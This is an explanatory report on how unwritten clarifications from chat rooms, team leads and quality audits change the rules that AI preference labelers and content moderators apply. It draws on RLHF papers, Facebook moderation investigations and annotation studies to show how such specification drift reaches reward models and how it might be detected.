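# How informal clarifications change the rules that AI data labelers follow

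## Written guidelines, labels and the rules labelers apply

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. They pay labelers, whom some sources call annotators or raters, to read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. They then adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind labelers picked. The developer, or a vendor working for it, issues written guidelines, the official document on how to judge, and expects labelers to apply them to whatever comes up rather than choose by taste alone.

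No set of written guidelines covers every case. Labelers ask questions, and the answers come in a chat room, an FAQ or a note from a quality reviewer. One answer can influence thousands of later judgments without being added to the guidelines.

### One preference pair, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to take. A chatbot generates two answers. Answer A names two common painkillers, gives the usual maximum doses and suggests water and rest. Answer B gives the same information in fewer words and adds that the user should see a doctor. A labeler reads both and picks B. The two answers to one prompt, with the label "B is better", make up a preference pair.

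The label is only a comparison. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown. Some interfaces let labelers record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have often reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training on them.

The developer then trains a reward model on many such pairs. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

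$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that a labeler prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 95% if A leads by three. The difference in scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers A. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used scores in this sense in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, when they trained an OpenAI model to summarize Reddit posts.

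Training looks for scores that make the actual labels as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.7, which implies a 38% chance that the labeler prefers B. The labeler chose B, so the penalty is 0.97; it would have been 0.47 for A. The training step raises B's score and lowers A's, with larger changes for more surprising labels. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to track the features that preferred answers tend to have. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36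 pairs per prompt.

In the last step the chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximized was, in its basic form,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

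where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how much straying costs. The 31,000 or so prompts in this step carried no human labels at all. If the reward model has picked up an odd preference, no labeler is there to overrule it.

### Why training follows the labels

The penalty for the reward model contains a prompt, two answers and the fact that one of them won. The guidelines appear nowhere in it. They can affect the reward model only through the choices labelers make, and where those choices depart from the document, training follows the choices. (Model graders, AI models that judge outputs from written instructions, are different in this respect, since the instructions are part of their input.)

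The stored record also omits the labeler's reasons. The labeler may have picked B because it was shorter, or because a team lead had said the day before that answers with a line about seeing a doctor should win. The record is the same either way, and only a pattern across many pairs could show which reason applied. A reward model can learn that pattern even if nobody wrote the rule down.

Ouyang and colleagues found a probable case of this in their own model, InstructGPT, which hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Labelers may have come to favor answers that hedge, and the reward model then picked up the preference. The researchers ran no experiment to confirm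 this, so it remains a guess, though they were well placed to make it. They also listed themselves among the people whose preferences the model reflects, because they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

This report uses four terms to distinguish the written guidelines from what labelers do in practice. A *clarification* is any answer or comment about how to judge a kind of case, given after the guidelines went out. A *working rule* is a rule labelers follow in practice, whether or not it is in the written guidelines. The *applied specification* is the full set of working rules at a given time. *Specification drift* is change in the applied specification that the written guidelines do not record.

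From the start, labelers usually apply more rules than the written guidelines contain. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers six qualities of a good summary, in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They gave no firm rule for trading one quality off against another, which they described as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback". This is a sensible way to teach a hard judgment, but it means that nobody could have learned all the labelers' rules from the document alone.

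### An invented example: the doctor line

The following case is invented, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

Three teams of equal size compare chatbot answers to health questions. Under their guidelines, they should prefer the more helpful answer unless it is unsafe. In 20% of the pairs, exactly one answer tells the user to see a doctor. For the first two weeks, each team chooses that answer in 50% of those pairs. On day 15, one team lead writes in the team's chat that if only one answer tells the user to see a doctor, labelers should choose it. From then on, that team chooses it in 95% of such pairs. The other two teams stay at 50%, and nobody edits the guidelines.

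Under the team lead's message, labelers check whether an answer mentions seeing a doctor instead of judging whether it is dangerous. The team lead can fairly say that this only spells out the safety exception when the question is about chest pain, since an answer that doesn't mention a doctor may well be unsafe. That defense doesn't hold for a question about a paper cut. Under the guidelines, labelers would choose the answer that better explains how to clean the cut, but under the message they would choose a worse explanation if it ended with a line about seeing a doctor.

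The change affects a small share of labels but has a large effect on the pairs it touches. In one team, a net 45 in every 100 doctor-line pairs switch winners, which is 9% of that team's labels and 3% of all labels. If nothing else separates the two kinds of answer on average, a 50% win rate corresponds to a score gap of zero in the Bradley-Terry formula, and a 95% win rate to a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. A reward model trained only on this team's new labels would tend toward that 2.9-point gap. Across all three teams, the win rate is 65% and the gap is about 0.6 points. How much that matters depends on what the developer does with the mixture of labels.

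### What counts as drift

Labels can vary because of random error as well as drift. A labeler who misreads a pair at the end of a long shift might well choose the other answer the next morning. Getting a second or third opinion on the same pair removes much of this noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Extra opinions from the team in the example would not remove the doctor rule, because everyone there has read the same message.

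Labelers also disagree in stable ways. For example, a former nurse may always have favored answers that send people to a doctor, while a colleague has always considered such advice padding. They will disagree about the same pairs in week one and week ten. This is not drift, because neither labeler has changed, but it is a problem for whoever trains the model. Ouyang and colleagues warned that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases.

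An announced policy change also changes the labels. If the developer had issued a new version of the guidelines on day 15 with the doctor rule in it, win rates would have jumped in much the same way, presumably in all three teams. The difference is that a dated document would have recorded the change, so anyone who had it could explain the jump.

The instructions for InstructGPT's labelers changed during the project. While labeling the training data, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues disclose this change, but the excerpt they printed comes from the evaluation instructions, so a reader who assumes it applied to the training data would get the priorities backwards.

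Stiennon and colleagues had earlier used the term "labeler drift" for the possibility that labelers' criteria shift gradually over time. They checked for it and found nothing beyond noise. Specification drift as defined here also includes sudden shifts, such as those a single chat message can cause, and shifts within a single team. It excludes changes recorded in the guidelines. The term "drift" does not imply that the judgments got worse, since a team lead may well have noticed something that the guideline writers missed.

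### Agreement rates and Cohen's kappa

The usual check on labels is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two people pick the same answer. Random guessing between two options gives 50%. In two studies, trained people disagreed on roughly one pair in four. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data.

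Difficulty accounts for some of the disagreement. Among the researchers in the summarization project, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion evidently goes with higher agreement, but a group can also use it to settle on a rule that its guidelines do not contain.

A raw agreement rate flatters labelers who nearly always give the same answer, because they would often coincide without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

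$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each labeler chose at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows kappa for the invented example, in which two labelers judge the same 100 doctor-line pairs. Their starting agreement rate is 74%, close to the published figures.

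| The two labelers | Both pick the doctor line | Both pick the other answer | They differ | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same team, before day 15 | 37 | 37 | 26 | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Both in the team with the chat message, after day 15 | 91 | 1 | 8 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| One in that team, one in another, after day 15 | 49 | 4 | 47 | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |

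Inside the team with the new rule, agreement rises from 74% to 92% while kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.16. Two labelers who each pick the doctor line 95% of the time would agree on about 90 pairs in 100 by chance, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are weighing the answers. A manager who watches only the agreement rate would conclude that the team had improved.

The two teams clearly disagree on these pairs, but the pairs are only a fifth of the work. If agreement on everything else stays at 74%, the overall rate between the teams drops to about 70%, which people could easily attribute to a hard batch. Even that drop is visible only if both teams label the same pairs. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT had only one labeler each, to limit costs. In the summarization project, 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. Detecting a change of this size requires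 tests aimed at particular kinds of pairs.

Neither measure compares the labels with the guidelines. Two labelers can reach a kappa of 1 by applying a rule that nobody ever approved.

### Who does this work in 2026

Some developers employ their own labelers, but many buy the work from vendors. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor usually agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, with the early ones used partly for calibration. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen, and OpenAI and Meta among their clients. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than four million US dollars a day.

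Many of these contractors are specialists. PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters have advertised 400 dollars an hour for civil rights attorneys. On a project at the vendor Snorkel, software developers help improve Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code by comparing code from two models and picking the better one. dev.ua reported in June that the developers do not know which versions they are judging. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

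AI models now also supply part of the feedback. In its notice on model training, Anthropic lists both ratings from people and Constitutional AI, its method for training a model to follow written principles. The leading developers have not published how they divide the work between people and models, and Lambert calls the exact balance in the latest models unknown. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

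Labelers may know very little about where their work goes. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Mercor's contractors, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, several hundred people in a Slack channel wrote prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Nobody told Katya whose model it was. Managers spoke only of "the client", so labelers had no way to ask the company that would train on their answers about the guidelines. In a later job, she was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The onboarding call for that job began 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

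## Mapping the channels and how an answer becomes a rule

Katya could not take a hard case to "the client", but she could ask a manager or another labeler. Anyone who wants to know which rules labelers apply has to start by listing channels like these, because labelers will have learned most of the rules missing from the guidelines through one of them.

A useful map of the channels records who may answer in each one, who sees the answer, how long it lasts, and what happens to a labeler who ignores it. In the invented example, the team lead posted the doctor rule in one team's chat, so the other two teams never saw it. The message stayed in the chat, where an investigator could find it. If the team lead had given the rule on a call instead, the labels would have changed just as much, but nobody could have looked up why. How long labelers kept to the rule would depend partly on whether a reviewer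 marked them wrong for breaking it.

It helps to ask managers and labelers separately for the list of channels. Managers can name the channels they set up, and labelers can add the ones they use when the official answer takes two days. A good opening question for a labeler is who they asked the last time the guidelines didn't settle a case.

### Channels in AI labeling projects

Stiennon and colleagues described the channels in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project in unusual detail. They ran a shared chat room where labelers asked clarifying questions and discussed difficult comparisons with each other. They also held office hours and occasionally talked through disagreements with a labeler on a video call. During paid training, labelers sometimes immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. These channels differ in authority, because a researcher answers questions in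 office hours, while another labeler may well answer first in the chat room.

The project also had an FAQ, which the researchers built from the questions of a small first group of labelers. Labelers rated the accuracy of summaries from 1 to 7, and they needed the FAQ to understand what a 6 meant. Under the rubric, a summary with any claim that was not in the post, however small, could get at most a 5, and a summary with no incorrect or misleading statements got a 7. That left no obvious use for a 6, and a note in the rubric sent confused labelers to the FAQ.

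Recent projects use similar channels but often split them between groups. For *TukaBench* (2026), a set of prompts for testing chatbot safety in African languages, the researchers gave each language team its own private Slack channel and FAQ. The FAQs covered issues such as how to treat the names of foreigners unfamiliar to local readers, or prompts that refer to Western legal systems. This kept the work consistent within each language. But with fourteen annotators across seven languages, a question could easily get seven separate answers unless the researchers, who took part in every channel, passed the first answer on to the other teams.

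Other answers reach only one person. Annotators on *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of exam-style questions in Urdu, could email the administrators about cases they could not resolve, or flag a question and attach a note for a reviewer. But their target pace was 15 to 30 seconds per question, including time to look up facts. Writing an email takes longer than that, so annotators probably settled many doubtful cases on their own.

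A meeting can change the rules partway through labeling a dataset. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), researchers hired five graduate students in political science to annotate contributions to a French public consultation. After a third of the work, the researchers met with four of the five to discuss difficulties, including contributions that two annotators had treated very differently. If the meeting settled anything, labels from before and after it follow different rules, and the fifth annotator would have kept following the old ones until someone passed on the changes.

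The project closest to preference labeling is *MENLO* (2025), in which people rated pairs of AI answers in 47 language varieties. A vendor supplied three annotators per language, and the researchers hired one expert for each of 43 languages. The experts had two or three live question sessions a week, and the vendor's annotators had one. Both groups could send hard questions to an escalation log. The vendor also prepared its own training materials, including a video, quizzes and what the paper calls clarification documents. Anyone collecting the rules for this project would need those documents as well as the guidelines, because different people wrote the two.

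The *MENLO* researchers also checked the vendor's work against the experts' ratings, which they used as gold labels, or reference answers. Suppose the experts learned in a live session that a certain greeting counts as too formal. Unless someone repeated this in the vendor's weekly session, the vendor's annotators would first encounter the rule when a quality report counted their ratings as discrepancies.

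Commercial projects can have further layers, and they can end abruptly. On Katya's first project, according to 凤凰网, workers further down the line reviewed what the writers produced. Managers paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced in the Slack channel that it was over. An investigator who arrives after a project closes depends on the vendor having kept the messages.

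Labelers may also consult chatbots, a channel that no manager set up. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A labeler who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better gets a judgment from outside the project, and labelers who use the same chatbot will tend to make similar choices. Labelers risk dismissal if they admit to this, so a list of channels based on what they report will probably omit it.

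The table gives typical entries for each channel. An investigator should replace them with what people on the project report.

| Channel | Who answers | Who sees the answer | How long it lasts | What happens to a labeler who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat room | Researchers, team leads or other labelers | Members who are reading at the time or scroll back | Until newer messages bury it or someone closes the room | Often nothing |
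| FAQ or escalation log | Whoever has editing rights | Everyone with access, sometimes only one language team | Until someone edits it | Likely to lose a dispute with a reviewer |
| Live session or office hours | Researchers or vendor staff | Those who attend | In memory and notes, unless someone records it | Often nothing |
| Email or direct message | An administrator | One labeler | In one inbox | Often nothing |
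| Team lead | The lead, who may be guessing | One team or shift | Often until the lead changes | A correction, perhaps a warning |
| Quality score | A reviewer or a gold label | The labeler who made the "error" | In the error record and the labeler's habits | Lower score, retraining or dismissal |
| Other labelers | Anyone nearby | Whoever joins the discussion | As a habit | Often nothing |
| AI chatbot | A model outside the project | One labeler | Outside the project's records | Nothing, though using it may cost the job |

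### What changes when a vendor stands in between

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of channels between annotators and IBM researchers on the same task over about a year. The annotators wrote conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, and corrected its answers where necessary. Seven annotators were IBM staff, who could reach the researchers by email, Slack or video call and got immediate personal replies. Another 40 worked for an outside annotation company and could not contact the researchers. Their questions went through a company representative, who met the researchers weekly, received their answers in a batch and decided how to pass them on.

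After a pilot, the researchers gave both groups the same message: the conversations were too easy, and annotators should write questions that drew on more varied passages and that the chatbot would answer badly at first. The figures below are averages per conversation.

| | Internal, pilot | External, pilot | Internal, main phase | External, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
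| Answers the annotator corrected | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

The gap between the groups was small at first but grew large. Some of it arose because the internal annotators wrote longer conversations, but they also corrected about 92% of the chatbot's answers, compared with 71% in the external group. Both groups did better than in the pilot, so the message reached the external annotators too but had less effect on them.

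Pay and experience may explain more of the difference between the two groups than the channel does. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour, while the external annotators earned money only for each accepted conversation. Harder conversations take longer, so the external annotators had a reason to make theirs just hard enough to be accepted. The internal annotators were also more experienced. Five of the seven had at least five years in annotation, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The study shows that two groups can hear the same clarification and respond quite differently, but it does not isolate how much of the difference came from having a representative in between.

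### Facebook's four sources of truth

The fullest accounts of informal clarifications come from content moderation, where workers decide whether posts break a platform's rules. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor that moderated Facebook posts at an office in Phoenix. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the moderators appear under pseudonyms.

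Newton found that moderators had four places to look for the right decision. Facebook's guidelines came first, in a public version and a longer internal one. A 15,000-word companion document called Known Questions gave guidance on difficult points. Moderators had to cross-check it every day until Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines in 2018. Moderators also talked to one another, especially after events such as mass shootings, when they tried to agree on whether a graphic image should come down or stay up with a warning. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor correcting them.

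The remaining source was Workplace, a version of Facebook for companies. Official policy changes arrived every other Wednesday, but guidance on developing events went up almost daily, often on Workplace. Its feed ranked posts by engagement rather than date. During the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Moderators acted on whichever post they saw in the feed, and six people told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top. To establish which rule a moderator was following on a given afternoon, an investigator would therefore need both an archive of every post and the order in which the posts appeared on that person's screen.

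Moderators could also raise a hand and call over a "subject matter expert", a fellow contractor who earned one dollar an hour more. This took time from a workload of up to 400 posts a day, and managers asked for an explanation when a moderator's count slipped into the 200s. Putting questions to Facebook itself was harder still. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant managers discouraged such questions, apparently for fear of annoying the client.

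So the vendor's staff made up rules. Facebook's standards did not explicitly prohibit images of erotic asphyxiation. Three former moderators told Newton that a team leader filled the gap by allowing images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. This rule could not be inferred from Facebook's standards, but it is easy to apply and two people will usually agree on it, which helps a rule like this last.

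A Facebook spokeswoman disputed this picture, telling Newton that the stories did not reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors, in Phoenix or elsewhere. On a visit the company arranged, five volunteers, with their boss sitting beside them, said the job was challenging but that they felt supported. The dozen interviews in Phoenix are decent evidence that invented rules existed there, since several people gave the same account of the choking rule, but they can't establish how common such rules were across Facebook's more than 20 sites.

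### Quality scores as a channel

Workers can learn an unstated rule from their quality scores. In Phoenix, Facebook selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for audit. A Cognizant quality reviewer judged them again, and full-time Facebook employees checked a subset of the reviewer's decisions. These audits produced an "accuracy" score, with a target of 95%. The site as a whole was at about 92% when Newton wrote, and a moderator who fell below 95% risked dismissal.

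Accuracy here meant agreement with the auditor. One moderator complained that leaving up an obvious heroin sale counted as correct if the auditor also let it through. A moderator who rightly removed a post but chose the wrong reason was marked wrong. Moderators could appeal, but Cognizant had recently begun requiring a subject matter expert to approve each appeal before it reached the reviewer.

The doctor example shows how strongly such a target can enforce an unwritten rule. A labeler who hasn't seen the team lead's message picks the doctor line half the time, so a reviewer who always picks it will disagree on half of a fifth of the pairs, or 10% of the work. Even if the two agree on everything else, the labeler scores 90% and misses the target. A labeler who always follows the message will also score 90% with a reviewer who hasn't seen it. In both cases, the labeler can recover the lost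 points only by copying the reviewer.

Chance adds to the pressure. If an auditor checks 55 decisions, three disagreements lower the score to 94.5%. A moderator whose true agreement rate is 95% would have three or more disagreements in about half of all weeks. Such a moderator has good reason to learn each auditor's habits, and some moderators pressured auditors directly. One former auditor told Newton that moderators had waited by his car and threatened him over his decisions.

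AI projects use scores in similar ways. Stiennon and colleagues kept only trainees who agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of online comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, 14 annotators labeled sentiment, and 2% of their items had known answers. When an annotator's agreement dropped below a threshold, the researchers paused that person's work, retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases and required them to qualify again. Written guidelines are least likely to settle ambiguous cases, so the retraining passes on whatever the researchers have decided about them.

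An agreement score also doesn't show whether the annotator or the instructions caused a disagreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They separate error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions do not determine the answer. Both lower agreement. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the task is unclear.

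A team may choose a rule partly because it raises agreement. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had marked trial transcripts for sexist stereotypes. The speakers kept interrupting each other, and the team could not agree on whether a remark repeated three times in an exchange should count three times or once. They decided to mark whole exchanges, partly because this would raise agreement, so each repeated remark counted once. The researcher pointed out that hearing a claim five times affects a jury more than hearing it once. The new rule made the labels more consistent, but they no longer captured repetition, which was part of what the team had wanted to measure.

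Not every lab enforces agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, in its 2022 work on training a chatbot from human feedback, did not filter workers by agreement, though it banned a few whose data was very poor. The company hoped that varied judgments from many people would be worth about as much as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Stiennon and colleagues found some support for this approach, since dropping the workers with poorer agreement did not make their reward model more accurate. In projects like Anthropic's, an unwritten rule has to spread by persuasion or imitation and will probably spread less far.

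### "Premature death", from gap to definition

A second investigation of Facebook's moderators, BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* (2019), lets us follow individual questions through these channels. Its reporter interviewed current and former moderators and obtained hundreds of pages of leaked policy documents.

When Senator John McCain died of brain cancer in August 2018 at 81, some users posted memes that mocked him. Facebook's rules treated mockery of a death differently if the death was "premature", but did not define the word. Moderators had to decide whether it covered an old man who had died of an illness. One moderator who worked on appeals remembered a debate in the office about whether McCain's death counted as premature, given that he had outlived the average American man.

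Many moderators seem to have treated every death as premature. One told BuzzFeed News that they had also applied the rule to Aretha Franklin, who died of cancer at 76. A separate rule against mocking people with serious illnesses added to the confusion. Moderators even marked as cruel a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* about President Trump giving a medal to McCain's tumor.

Senior staff at Cognizant asked Facebook what "premature" meant only after McCain's televised funeral. A few months later, Facebook defined a premature death in its official policy as one caused by external forces, such as an accident, murder or suicide. McCain's death did not qualify, so users could mock him for dying, though they still could not mock him for having cancer.

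The moderators' guess was therefore wrong by Facebook's later standard, but nothing they could read at the time would have corrected it. Accuracy scores would not have revealed the error either if moderators and auditors in the same office both assumed that every death was premature, because their decisions would have matched. Someone who compared those decisions with the later definition could mistake them for carelessness, although the moderators were applying one rule consistently.

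### An overcorrection after XXXTentacion's death

Two months earlier, a question about posts on the death of the rapper XXXTentacion had reached Facebook sooner. He was shot dead in June 2018 while awaiting trial on charges that included domestic battery. Some users mocked his death, and others condemned him as an abuser. Moderators could delete a post, mark it as cruel, mark it as insensitive or leave it alone. They asked their team leaders, who told them to keep marking mockery as cruel even if the post called him an abuser. A former moderator recalled that, as a result, they ended up deleting posts that only condemned domestic abusers.

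Team leaders eventually raised the matter with Facebook, which told them the opposite. Facebook said the rule against mocking the dead did not protect XXXTentacion because he was a "violent criminal". This did not fit its written exception, which covered people convicted of a violent or sexual crime, because he had died before any verdict.

Moderators then stopped marking posts about him as cruel, including posts that had nothing to do with his record. One moderator said the site swung "shockingly far in the other direction" and that people could make cruel jokes about murder in general as long as he was the punchline. Facebook had answered a question about one man, but nobody had told moderators why he was an exception or how far the exception went, so they treated the answer as permission for a kind of joke.

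The team leaders' first answer covered too much, and moderators then read Facebook's reply too broadly as well. That reply came from the highest level, so authority alone does not stop a clarification from being applied too widely. A reward model trained on decisions like these would have learned from both periods.

### From a local answer to a working rule

Both cases began with a gap in the rules, and better communication would not have closed every such gap. Tarleton Gillespie, a Microsoft researcher who studies moderation, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook acted as though its policies were clear at the top and only needed passing down. Gillespie thought they were unclear there too, because users keep coming up with things nobody expected. Guideline writers also face a trade-off because a document that covers more cases takes longer to read, as one researcher told Harvey and colleagues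 in an interview. Official updates can open new gaps. Moderators had learned to leave up a post that was clearly selling marijuana if it did not explicitly say so. After a later update, they had to follow the "spirit of the policy" and delete it, and they could no longer be sure when the wording still counted.

Someone nearby then answers, usually because the queued work can't be put on hold. Phoenix had a policy team of six or seven people, but moderators said that one middle manager, who was not a Facebook employee, was mostly in charge of interpreting the rules. "The entire operation is leaning on one guy's understanding," one of them told the reporter. Over the Christmas holidays of 2018, Facebook's replies slowed so much that moderators assumed its teams had time off.

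Answers spread unevenly. Team leaders in Phoenix entered questions for Facebook in a spreadsheet, and many of those questions never got a reply. Sometimes only one moderator received an answer that others needed, so people kept asking the same question. Even guidance that went to everyone could be late. In June 2019 a photograph of a drowned Salvadoran father and his small daughter circulated worldwide, and moderators wondered whether drowning was a "violent" death. More than 24 hours passed before leaders at Cognizant posted that it was. That decision also changed the rule for a photograph nobody had been asking about. The next morning, the leaders posted that a 2015 photograph of a drowned Syrian boy would lose its exception and get the same warning screen.

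Scoring can then turn an answer into a requirement. Labelers lose points for ignoring whichever version the reviewers have heard, whether or not anyone with authority has approved it. If reviewers have heard different versions, labelers may have to follow a different rule for each reviewer.

Finally, people forget where the rule came from. A former moderator told BuzzFeed News that most people at that level could not tell whether a clarification came from Facebook or from someone at Cognizant. A team leader's guess then looks the same as official policy to the people who apply it. If a labeler calls something "the rule", the labeler probably follows it, but the lab may never have decided it. An investigator has to trace the rule back to a message, a meeting or a person, and should expect the trail to end at the vendor fairly often.

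An answer can skip some of these stages. Facebook put its definition of "premature death" into the official policy, and managers in Phoenix corrected some mistaken agreements on the spot. A Facebook spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that communicating the rules efficiently was "a constant effort" and that the rules had to evolve as society does. The company had also recently given outside moderators a new way to suggest policy changes. That would help with questions that got stuck at the vendor, but not with answers that had already spread.

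### Where preference labeling differs from moderation

Moderators decide whether a post breaks a rule, so their decisions are supposed to have an official answer, but preference labeling often has none. A developer that copied Facebook's 95% target would be asking for a level of agreement that OpenAI's own researchers reached only on comparisons they had discussed. Labelers could hardly reach it without working out shared rules among themselves. The pressure to conform is weaker than it was in Phoenix if the developer sets a lower target or doesn't filter by agreement.

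Labelers also often work under less time pressure than moderators. A moderator spent less than 30 seconds on a post, and news events produced new kinds of posts within hours. Katya's tasks took several hours each, and researchers who send out work in batches can answer questions before the next one. On a small project where the researchers are in the chat room, as Stiennon and colleagues were, a wrong guess may be corrected within minutes.

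In other respects, mistakes are harder to catch in preference labeling than in content moderation. Moderators' mistakes are public. After Burt Reynolds died in September 2018, moderators removed a famous nude photograph of him because it broke the rules. Fans complained, reporters covered the story, and by the next day Facebook had promised to restore the posts. The moderators learned of the exception four days later. Users don't see preference labels, so nobody outside will complain about a strange one. Moderators also had to select a reason for each removal, whereas a preference pair records only the choice.

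Unlike a moderator's decision, which acts directly on one post, a labeler's choice has an effect only through what the developer does with it, and developers may dispute that it reaches the model at all. In September 2025, the *Guardian* reported on people who rate AI answers for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. If so, an unwritten rule among those raters would distort Google's measurements rather than its training data. Such a rule could still affect a product indirectly if a company releases whichever version of a model its raters score higher.

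## Detecting that the applied rules have changed

A list of channels shows how a new rule could have reached labelers. To find out whether labelers now judge differently, an investigator has to compare labels from different times or teams.

The agreement rate, which many projects already track, is poorly suited to detecting rule changes. It compares labelers with each other, so it can stay the same or even rise when they all change together. In the doctor example, agreement on doctor-line pairs within the affected team rose from 74% to 92%. If the team lead had posted the message to all three teams, agreement between the teams on those pairs would have risen too.

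### Groups that agree internally but differ from each other

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, studied what happens when separate groups each work toward high internal agreement. Twelve researchers, all co-authors of the paper, worked in pairs that stood in for six research groups. They rated chatbot replies to short dialogues from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each quality came with a one-sentence definition, and the pairs worked out the rest themselves. They settled hard cases one by one and kept to those answers, much as judges follow earlier decisions in common law, which gives the paper its title.

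The two members of Groups 1 and 2 each rated 50 replies independently, learned their kappa and discussed their differences for 30 minutes on a recorded video call. They then rated the same 50 replies again in a new order, and repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7 and they got a new set. Kappa fell in both groups at first because the new replies raised cases the pairs had not discussed, but both reached 0.7 again on the second attempt. Some of this agreement may come from memory, since people were rating replies they had just discussed. The other four groups got new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7 in five rounds.

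All six groups arrived at similar rules for appropriateness but different rules for information content. Group 1 scored how specific a reply was. Group 2 counted sentences and checked whether the information was valid, so a short reply could not get a 5 however specific it was. Groups 3 and 6 looked at the reply alone and counted the new facts in it. Groups 4 and 5 also considered the conversation, and gave a relevant reply at least a 3 even if it added nothing new.

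These choices affected which chatbot ranked highest. The replies came from ten sources, one of them human. The language model GPT-3 had the highest average rating for information content in Group 4 (4.31) but tied for the lowest in Group 3 (2.77). Someone who saw only one group's ratings would have had no reason to doubt them.

Lee and colleagues also gave each group's written guidelines to crowd workers. The table shows kappa between workers.

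| Pairs of crowd workers | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
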